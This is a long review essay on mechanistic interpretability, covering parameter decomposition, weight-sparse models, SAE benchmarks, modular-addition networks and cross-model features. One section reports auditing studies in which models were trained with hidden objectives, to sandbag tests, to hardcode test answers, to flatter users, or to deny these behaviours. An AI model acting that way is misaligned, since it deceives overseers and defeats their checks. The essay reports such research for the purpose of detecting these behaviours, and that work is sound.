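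Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders trained for the same purpose, matching the model's final predictions. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 under the conditions they had trained for, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 1.6 to 3.5 on inputs that included errors from earlier layers, as did transcoders trained on inputs with errors when they were given clean ones. They had learned to compensate for particular errors. VPD did about equally well on both kinds of input, which is good evidence that it stays closer to the model's own computation.

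The adversary can still break the decomposition if it searches long enough. After 20 steps of searching, the divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to be more robust, but not completely robust, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise to reject a sound decomposition. They have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

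The most encouraging result is that the number of parts in use stayed about the same when the team repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the capacity. The quality of the reconstruction also stayed about the same. The transcoders they tested used more features with larger dictionaries. VPD therefore avoids one of the main problems with SAEs.

### Attention layers

VPD treats attention weights like any others. This is a real advantage over the original attribution graphs, which froze attention.

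An attention score depends on a query matrix, which reads the later token, and a key matrix, which reads the earlier one. If both are sums of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts. Leaving out the remainders and an adjustment for the distance between the tokens, it is

score = Σ_q Σ_k (v_q·x)(u_q·u_k)(v_k·y)

where x and y are the later and earlier activations, q runs over the query parts and k over the key parts. In the layer that the team studied most, 15 query parts and 48 key parts were in use. That makes 720 pairs, few enough to list.

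One pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. Both of its parts are needed on more than 96% of tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query parts had little effect. Another pair links forms of "to be" with an earlier "it", but sometimes that "it" is in an earlier sentence and unrelated to the verb.

The pair for recent tokens works across several attention heads, so researchers who study one head at a time would see only part of the mechanism. The pair for "to be" and "it" acts mainly in one head, with a small contribution from a second.

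### Six parts or 150

The team also drew attribution graphs with these parts as the nodes. For "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the parts responsible, the researchers removed as many as they could while keeping that prediction, once with the adversary and once without. They then tested both sets:

| How they chose the parts | Parts kept | "her" with only these parts | With random amounts of the rest | With the adversary setting the rest |
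|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

In the six-part graph, one path carries the information that the princess is female to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes an object pronoun more likely. The six parts still give "her" when "lady" replaces "princess", and they pass the random test easily. However, the adversary can reduce the prediction to almost nothing using only parts that the graph leaves out.

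A second example shows that the easier tests can mislead. After "< u , v", the original model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one layer's attention output parts from the model cut this to 0.015, so that layer matters. But when the researchers removed the same parts from a graph of the prediction, without an adversary, the probability stayed near 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects a large fraction of the published work on finding subnetworks, because most methods choose what to keep without an adversary. They base this on how the methods work and on their own graphs, and did not test each published circuit. Their argument gives serious reason to doubt those circuits, but doesn't prove that any particular one is wrong.

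They also acknowledge the limits of their own graphs. An arrow shows how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. They traced the two strongest paths among the 150 parts and did not try to explain the rest. Their method for grouping parts into larger mechanisms can't link parts that act on different tokens, and they have no general measure of how simple a part is.

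As a practical test, they edited one part that responds to the eyes of emoticons, to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. They chose this task because the relevant parts were easy to find.

### Do other runs find the same parts?

To compare decompositions from different seeds, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar part in the other run for each part and averaged the cosine similarities:

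| What they compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD parts | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| CLTs, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| CLTs, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |

The figure for whole parts is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices equals the similarity of their read directions multiplied by the similarity of their write directions, and 0.48 × 0.52 is about 0.25. The figure is still far above the 0.01 for untrained parts, so the parts from different runs have something in common. An average can't show whether a core of parts reappears in every run, as with SAEs, or nearly all of them change somewhat.

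Decompositions of different sizes also had low similarity to one another. The stable total of about 10,000 parts is therefore weaker evidence for a fixed inventory than it first seems, because the number of parts varied less between runs than the parts themselves did. The researchers doubt that there is a single correct decomposition and suspect there may be a range of equally faithful ones. They value faithfulness above agreement between seeds. That may be the right priority, but it means giving up the idea of one complete list that every laboratory would find.

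The closest thing to an outside replication had poor results. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) ran VPD on one weight matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four examples that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out, so guessing would score 0.20. VPD's parts scored 0.37 on GPT-2, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. Counting only the stronger activations, as Goodfire had done, still left the two larger models near chance.

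This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, which came from decomposing all the layers of a different model together. Cao and colleagues also used VPD as the baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it well. But their result means nobody has yet shown VPD working on even a moderately sized model.

Their own method scored 0.57 to 0.68 on the same test. It ties each part to a feature in the model's activations and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output. It also drops VPD's penalty for parts that fail to add up to the original weights, because that penalty had mixed or negative effects. The more readable parts are therefore not yet guaranteed to form a complete list of what is in the weights.

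Other people have reused the published decomposition. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, fine-tuned the same 67-million-weight model through its parts and got better results after switching to a single part whose label mentioned only German. This supports the labels, but doesn't test whether running the decomposition again would find the same part.

### Training a model to be readable

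Another approach is to train a model that is easier to take apart. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small OpenAI models on Python code. After each training step, they set most weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had few connections and a person could follow them.

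They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it, replacing the activations of everything outside it with their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines the matching closing mark.

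The circuit for nested lists led to the prediction that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the detector gives 1 for each opening bracket and 0 otherwise. Ten tokens in, a flat list averages 0.1 and a nested one 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But 40 tokens in, the nested list averages only 0.05, which falls below the threshold. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the model did make this mistake.

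Ordinary models of similar ability had the same weakness, which is some evidence that the result applies beyond weight-sparse models, though it doesn't show that they use the same circuit. Gao and colleagues are also developing "bridges", which translate activations between a weight-sparse model and an existing ordinary one, but they describe their results as preliminary. A bridged model would still be a substitute for the original, so researchers would have to check its faithfulness, as they do with transcoders.

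The main drawback is that, for a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its predictions worse, though it also makes its circuits smaller. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They say models with so many zero weights are very inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Each of the three circuits they examined closely took about a day's work, even though they had chosen tasks that looked simple.

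#### A circuit for a nonsense task

Even in these models, a small circuit can be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. Drori then searched for a circuit that performs an absurd task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough to do this correctly more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for predicting "he" and "she".

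Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The two people had opposite genders in every sentence used to find the circuit, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the original model was still right 81% of the time, so it was probably matching the first name. Drori repeated the search with 100 seeds, and many of the successful runs found circuits that got almost all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

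Drori blames the search for small circuits rather than weight-sparse training. The search also replaced removed activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which Drori thinks might have given more faithful circuits. Still, the failure is much like the one with the six-part princess graph. A search that rewards only small size and correct answers can find a circuit that the model doesn't use.

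### A list of parts and a table of answers

Checking that the parts add up to the whole model prevents the researchers from leaving out an inconvenient piece, but it doesn't show that they have divided the model in the right places. Biochemists had a similar problem with reading frames. An RNA can be divided into triplets in three ways, all of which account for essentially every letter, but a ribosome normally reads a gene in only one of them.

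Researchers could also list every codon before they knew what each one coded for. With parameter decomposition, the list of parts is a result of the method, and researchers still have to find out what each part does. A part may do different things in different contexts. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) points out that most work on circuits explains a component only for one behaviour. The paper tests whether individual weights make sense across all the training data.

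Parts also affect one another in ways that codons mostly do not. With 10,000 parts there are about 50 million pairs, and the MLPs combine their effects nonlinearly. Most pairs probably don't matter, but the weights alone may not show which do. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, notes that large weights can connect components that are never active together, so a large weight can suggest a link that the model doesn't use.

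## Do the methods find the right answer when it is known in advance?

The methods sometimes find the right answer, but simpler methods often do as well or better. SAEs only partly recover features that researchers have planted in artificial data. When researchers plant hidden behaviours in language models, clever prompting has usually revealed more than examining the models' internals. In the best-known success, a 2025 game, three of four teams found an objective that Anthropic had hidden in a model.

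These tests are the closest interpretability has come to the check that made the poly-U experiment persuasive, in which Nirenberg and Matthaei compared their product with real polyphenylalanine. Nobody has a sample of a language model's true features to compare against, so researchers have to build something whose contents they already know.

### Planted features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations, made without a language model from 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. A program chooses which features are present, gives each one a strength and adds their directions, as in the toy example of French, dogs and cooking. About 34 features are present at a time.

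To make the data more realistic, the program makes some features much more common than others and makes some tend to occur together. It also arranges 10,880 of the features in trees, where a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 4,096 features, and matched every SAE feature to the true feature with the closest direction. They then measured precision (how often the true feature was present when the SAE feature was active) and recall (how often the SAE feature was active when the true feature was present). The F1 score combines the two:

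F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best average F1 any of the SAEs achieved was about 0.88, which is the score that a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.82 would give. Linear probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect one property each, averaged 0.974. So a simple method could read the features from the activations almost perfectly, but the SAEs missed some of this information.

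The probes had a large advantage because they were trained on the right answers, while the SAEs had to find the features without them. The SAEs also had room for only a quarter of the features, which makes them more likely to mix several into one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size deliberately, since SAEs for real models are probably too small as well, and they think a good SAE should work despite this limit.

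Knowing the true features also showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Matching pursuit SAEs pick features one at a time, subtracting each from the activation before picking the next. They reconstructed the activations best, but their features matched the true ones poorly. When the same number of features had to share fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved even as the match got worse. These SAEs were using accidental overlaps between directions.

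*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same artificial data to check some of the scores researchers use to compare SAEs on real models. Two of the six evaluations it audited did badly. Both remove the SAE features most closely tied to a concept and measure the effect on probes. In some settings, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. One of the scores could even be negatively correlated with how well an SAE had recovered the true features.

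The other evaluations were more sensible but often too noisy to separate similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of one design on a real model, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On several others, a different variant won with each seed. A researcher who ran such a test with only one seed could easily mistake luck for a better design.

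### A network small enough to test completely

Some networks have so few possible inputs that researchers can run them all. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113) and eventually got nearly all the others right.

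The network places each number on several circles, much as larger models seem to do when they add. On circle k, the number a is at the angle 2πka/113. The network combines the positions of a and b and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where each α is a weight. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. One circle would not be enough, because an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998 on circle 14. But on the other four circles its cosines are −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one 5.

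This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to the level of guessing, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the earlier work described what went into the MLP and what came out, but not how the MLP turned one into the other. Running every input can confirm that the MLP does this without explaining how.

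Yip and colleagues filled this gap for a closely related network. They found that each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle, and k includes the factor 2π/p, where p is the number the network divides by. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. With this account, the researchers could put a limit on the MLP's error without running every pair, which is good evidence that they understood the MLP.

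#### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described the related network in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They found that a small design change seemed to make a network learn a different method. They called the original method the clock because it adds angles. When they fixed the attention to weight all tokens equally, the network instead seemed to average the two points on the circle and use the direction of the midpoint. They called this method the pizza because the midpoints lie inside the circle.

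A clock face shows how it works. Seen from the centre, the midpoint of 1 and 5 is in the direction of 3, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself, which has no direction. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although they add up to 10 and 1 and 7 add up to 8.

A pizza network should therefore be less confident about numbers nearly opposite on its circles, and this one was. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

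A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), disputes that there were two methods. It argues that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from several of its remainders.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then re-examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's group had published. They grouped the neurons by frequency and found that the inputs to each group formed the same filled disc in both networks, the shape expected of a pizza network. The researchers conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

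The accounts all describe these networks as using circles and a few frequencies, but they differ on how the networks combine the two numbers, even though anyone can read every weight and run every input. Two groups also reported different algorithms for networks trained under identical conditions to combine permutations. Researchers know the right output for every input, but they have no independent knowledge of the right mechanism to check their accounts against.

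### Tasks with known labels

In a large language model, researchers can at least choose a task with known labels and compare interpretability tools with simpler methods on it. Three such comparisons in 2025 were discouraging for SAEs.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests almost perfectly, even for kinds of request that were not in the training data. Probes restricted to a few SAE features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team made SAE research a lower priority as a result.

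*AxBench*, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards that concept. Prompting the model worked best for steering. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB), by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, tested how well methods could find the parts of a model responsible for a task, or the place where it stores a particular variable. At finding variables, a method trained with labels did best, and SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons.

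In the 2026 results with planted features, probes also beat SAEs, even when the data had exactly the structure that SAEs assume. But probes do a narrower job, because someone has to name the property in advance. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence, because it shows that information is present but not that the model uses it.

#### Planted rules

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether tools can find what a model uses. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car and have to decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depends on only one to four of those facts.

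They also controlled what the models would say about themselves, training a third to explain their real rule, a third to give a false explanation, and a third to give none. This matters because a tool can seem to reveal something hidden when the model would have explained it if asked.

For each model, an AI agent saw ten decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool. It then had to predict the model's other decisions. These were the average accuracies:

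| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanation was truthful. When the explanation was missing or false, the most useful tool was relevance patching, a gradient method that estimates how much each part of the input affects the decision. It helped even more with identifying which facts were in the rule, raising the F1 score from 61.6% to 78.4% for models that gave no explanation. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

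The SAE features didn't help because they mostly failed to distinguish facts the model used from facts that were merely in the prompt. In one analysis, SAE signals picked out the facts in the rule no better than guessing. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the results and found only modest gains over relevance patching.

### Planted secrets

Auditing games are closer to how people want to use interpretability. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and others try to find it without knowing what it is.

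In the first well-known game, in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. (Reward models grade a model's answers during training.) Three of the four teams found this objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

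The team without access to the model's internals did worse, but it also lacked the training data, so the game doesn't show how much of the difference came from looking inside the model. The experiment was also very small, with four teams and one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later game about models that deliberately underperform on tests, access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify them.

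AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so it can repeat the game many times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which made 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

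The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's activations. Another language model wrote many openings for ordinary text, and the target continued them outside the usual chat format. A similar tool that made the target write the user's messages reached 53.2%.

Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and SAEs gave little benefit overall. One kind of steering, meant to make the models more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. It made the models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

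SAEs helped in one case. Some models' responses about particular laws were sceptical of AI regulation. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 with the text-continuation tool.

A tool can also find a good clue that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The SAEs showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might get more from the same SAEs.

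Text continuation may have succeeded partly because of how the behaviours were planted. Half of the models had been trained on documents describing their behaviour, and the tool had them write more documents. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on those models. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, especially those given the more effective training not to admit their behaviour. For that group, the hardest, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

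### Do planted answers carry over to natural models?

A tool that finds planted behaviours may not find those that arise in normal training. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model briefly on a narrow set of examples, which can leave unusually clear traces.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. The researchers gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often.

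The versions still differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then trained new models on the outputs of the first ones, a process called distillation. The new models showed the quirks about as often, but the oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%. It was 10.8% in the most realistic versions, where the quirk was part of the original training that came after the model learned to predict text.

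Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so this wasn't just random variation between runs, although Szablewski and colleagues checked only the cake quirk. They left SAEs out of the main results because they got so little useful signal from them. The other tools mostly worked best by comparing the model with a version from before the quirk, which an auditor of a normally trained model may not have.

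Tests that only involve talking to the model have a similar problem. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer medical questions. It found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model mentioned its bias and how often an auditor found it by conversation. A high score for prompting may therefore mean mainly that the model readily mentions what was planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

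The usual reply is that failures are still informative. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle with simple planted rules are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue the same about features, because SAEs made mistakes even on artificial data in which every feature was a straight direction. This weakens the explanation, which some people give, that SAEs do poorly on language models because the features there are not really straight directions.

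This reply works only if the planted case is easier than the natural one, which is more convincing for the artificial features than for the planted rules. *Pando* used publicly available SAEs and transcoders made before the researchers planted the rules, so their dictionaries may have had no features for those rules. A natural behaviour could be easier to find if it was already in the model when the dictionary was trained. The SAEs in AuditBench were also older than the behaviours they were meant to reveal.

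The reply also doesn't support the successes. Biochemists had a similar worry about artificial RNA, and they could answer it by checking against mutant proteins from living things. Interpretability researchers have few comparable checks, because they seldom know what causes a natural behaviour except through interpretability itself. Even the greater-than circuit in GPT-2, which Goodfire treated as a known answer, came from an earlier interpretability study.

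## Does interpretability have a finite table to fill?

Interpretability has no finite table to fill at present. Researchers can draw up finite lists of parts or of safety questions, but nobody has found a list that the network itself fixes, the way the ribosome fixes the 64 codons. The best evidence that such a list might exist is that different language models share some of their features, though the agreement is strongest when researchers train for it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped aiming for a complete account of a model, but some researchers elsewhere still think it's the right goal.

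### Sixty-four codons and 10^47 prompts

With 64 codons and 20 amino acids, 1,280 binding tests covered every combination. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000^10, or about 10^47, different prompts of ten tokens, the length of a short sentence. A computer that ran a trillion of these prompts every second would need about 3 × 10^27 years to run them all.

This comparison is a little unfair to interpretability. A stretch of RNA 300 letters long can have any of 4^300 sequences, about 4 × 10^180, but nobody had to test them all, because the ribosome treats a codon in nearly the same way wherever it appears. Knowing what each of the 64 codons does is enough to predict the protein from any of the sequences. Similarly, the number of possible prompts wouldn't matter much if a model handled all of them by combining a modest number of steps that always worked the same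 way.

If prompts have a maximum length, a finite table could list every prompt and the model's output for it. But that table would be far too long to use and would explain nothing. A useful table has to be much shorter than the list of inputs, and the fact that a model has a finite number of weights doesn't guarantee that one exists.

Even tiny networks show the problem. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One model with 10 weights reads two numbers and picks out the smaller, with about one error in 13,000. Its possible inputs fall into six regions, and within each region the output follows a simple linear formula. ARC explained the model by checking the regions one at a time.

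That approach soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with a network's depth. A larger model in the collection has 432 weights, and its task is to find the second-largest of ten numbers. It processes the numbers one at a time with 16 units, each of which is either on or off at each step, giving 160 on-or-off states per input. In theory this allows 2^160 patterns, or about 10^48, though most of them can never occur. The number of cases can still be very large, even though the weights take up fewer than 14,000 bits at ordinary precision.

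### No agreed units and no fixed answers

In 1961 biochemists weren't certain how long a codon was, but they agreed that the table would match RNA letters to amino acids. Interpretability researchers don't agree on what either column of their table should list. The unit might be a neuron, an SAE feature, a transcoder feature or a piece of the weights. The researcher's settings and the random seed partly determine which learned units are found. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs continuing help from philosophers to clarify its concepts.

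Interpretability also has no fixed set of possible answers like the 20 amino acids. In their 2025 survey, Lindsey and colleagues list eight open questions about how models work, such as how a model tracks which facts belong to which person or object, and to what extent it stores a piece of knowledge in one place or in several. Most are "how" or "to what extent" questions, so nobody can list the possible answers in advance. Another open question is whether models form new circuits in response to a prompt, unlike any they needed in training. If they do, even a perfect list of a model's existing circuits would be incomplete.

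An explanation can also be right at one level and leave out another, as the clock and lookup-table accounts of addition may each do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that when researchers find one computation behind a behaviour, they often can't tell whether it is sufficient or only one of several working together. Most methods for finding circuits explain only a single output token, so if a model gradually misled someone over a long conversation, the explanation might not be contained in any single graph.

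Finally, the genetic code stayed the same while biochemists worked on it, but AI developers keep releasing new models. Researchers usually train new SAEs for each model and label all the features again, so a complete table for one model might be out of date before anyone finished it.

These are good reasons to doubt that a table exists, but they are mostly observations about the field today. They would be much weaker if several groups using different methods found the same units in several models, without agreeing on them beforehand.

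### Could anyone hold the explanation in mind?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object that a complete explanation of a model would be too big for people to use. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour at least a billion times, to less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. They quote a similar remark by Geoffrey Hinton that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians in images, the problem would have been solved long ago.

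Their main worry about safety is that compression loses the rare cases. Much of a model's complexity may exist to handle situations that no simple rule covers, which are often where something goes wrong. They recommend starting with patterns across many neurons, much as weather forecasters study pressure systems rather than individual molecules.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that a language model can't be explained in a paragraph, but that is a very strict limit. The codon table fits on half a page and lets a biologist read whichever gene they are interested in, though it doesn't compress the three billion letters of the human genome. An explanation of a language model could similarly have a short account of its general methods and a huge reference section for facts such as the capital of Texas. But a network stores its methods and its facts in the same weights, and nobody has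 a general way to separate them.

The article also notes that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. It uses this finding to argue for studying higher-level patterns, but the finding also suggests that some of those terabytes are redundant.

A short explanation isn't necessarily useful. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes judging an explanation's quality by its description length, with shorter being better. It acknowledges that the standard measure of complexity assumes unlimited computing power, which makes the measure a poor model of a human reader. For example, the training code, data and seed together determine a model's weights. The code may be only a few pages long, but reading it would tell you very little about how the model works.

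A footnote to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, gives a more moderate view. The team suspects that networks have some legible structure, which captures the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They think most successes so far came from the legible part. On this view, a short explanation can be true and useful but still miss the rare cases.

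Hendrycks and Hiscott would have to reconsider their position if a short account of a large model predicted its behaviour about as well on unusual inputs as on ordinary ones, but nobody has produced such an account.

### Do different models share features?

The most hopeful possibility is that networks have natural units that researchers haven't yet learned to find. If so, separately trained models should often have the same units, as nearly all living things use the same genetic code. Nobody knows a model's true features, but researchers can check whether they find the same features in different models, as they do with different seeds.

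#### Similar neighbours

Much of the evidence concerns a looser kind of agreement. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even when some models process text and others images. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says the evidence for convergence is overwhelming. But it says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to, and that the link between convergence and capability appears in only one measure of similarity.

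*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that two biases had exaggerated the similarity. The first makes wider models look more alike by chance. It affects measures that compare the overall arrangement of many inputs in each model's activation space. Even two unrelated models score above zero on these measures, and their score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of entries in an activation and n is the number of inputs.

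Measures that compare nearest neighbours have much less of this problem. One such measure finds the k nearest neighbours of each input in each model and calculates what fraction are the same. For n inputs, the fraction expected by chance is k/(n − 1), whatever the models' width. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, that is 1%.

The second bias comes from depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

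Gröger and colleagues corrected for both biases by shuffling the inputs of one model, which destroys any real correspondence, and using the shuffled scores as a baseline. The trend towards greater overall similarity then largely disappeared. Models still agreed to a significant extent about which inputs are neighbours, but not about the distances between inputs.

Overall convergence remains an open question, because Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for picking the best layers can itself make the trend disappear. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the overall and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so a difference between their scores is hard to interpret.

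Even a clear result here wouldn't supply a table. Two models may both place "dog" near "wolf" and far from "invoice", but many different sets of feature directions fit the same arrangement of points. Shared neighbours therefore show that models organise information in similar ways, but don't show that they build it from the same units.

#### One dictionary for several models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) tested shared features more directly. It trained one dictionary for four language models from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with about a billion weights. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use the same numbered features. Feature 500 therefore has a different direction in each model but should mean the same thing in all four.

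The four models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first matched up stretches of text on which all four could be compared. In half of the training steps, they put the four models' feature scores on the same scale and added them up to choose which features would be active. In the other half, they used only one model's scores, so that the dictionary would also work with a single model. They also trained the dictionary to reconstruct one model's activations from another model's feature strengths.

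With features selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. It also preserved the models' predictions almost as well. Its feature strengths correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separately trained SAEs that the researchers matched afterwards. The researchers could also attach a new model to the finished dictionary without changing its features or labels, which would help because new models come out every year.

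Because the training rewarded sharing, this shows that people can make a shared table for small models, but not that the models would have arrived at these features anyway. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested. But the labels carried over from one model to another even though they didn't train directly for shared meanings, which would be surprising if the models had little in common.

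*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) took a similar approach. It trained one SAE on four model families and connected a fifth model, OLMo, without retraining the SAE. The SAE left 10.6% of the variance in OLMo's activations unexplained, slightly less than for the original four. Individual features matched less closely across models. For each of 590 candidate features, the researchers compared the inputs that activated it most strongly in different models. The median overlap was 0.569, where 1 means identical inputs and 0 means none in common.

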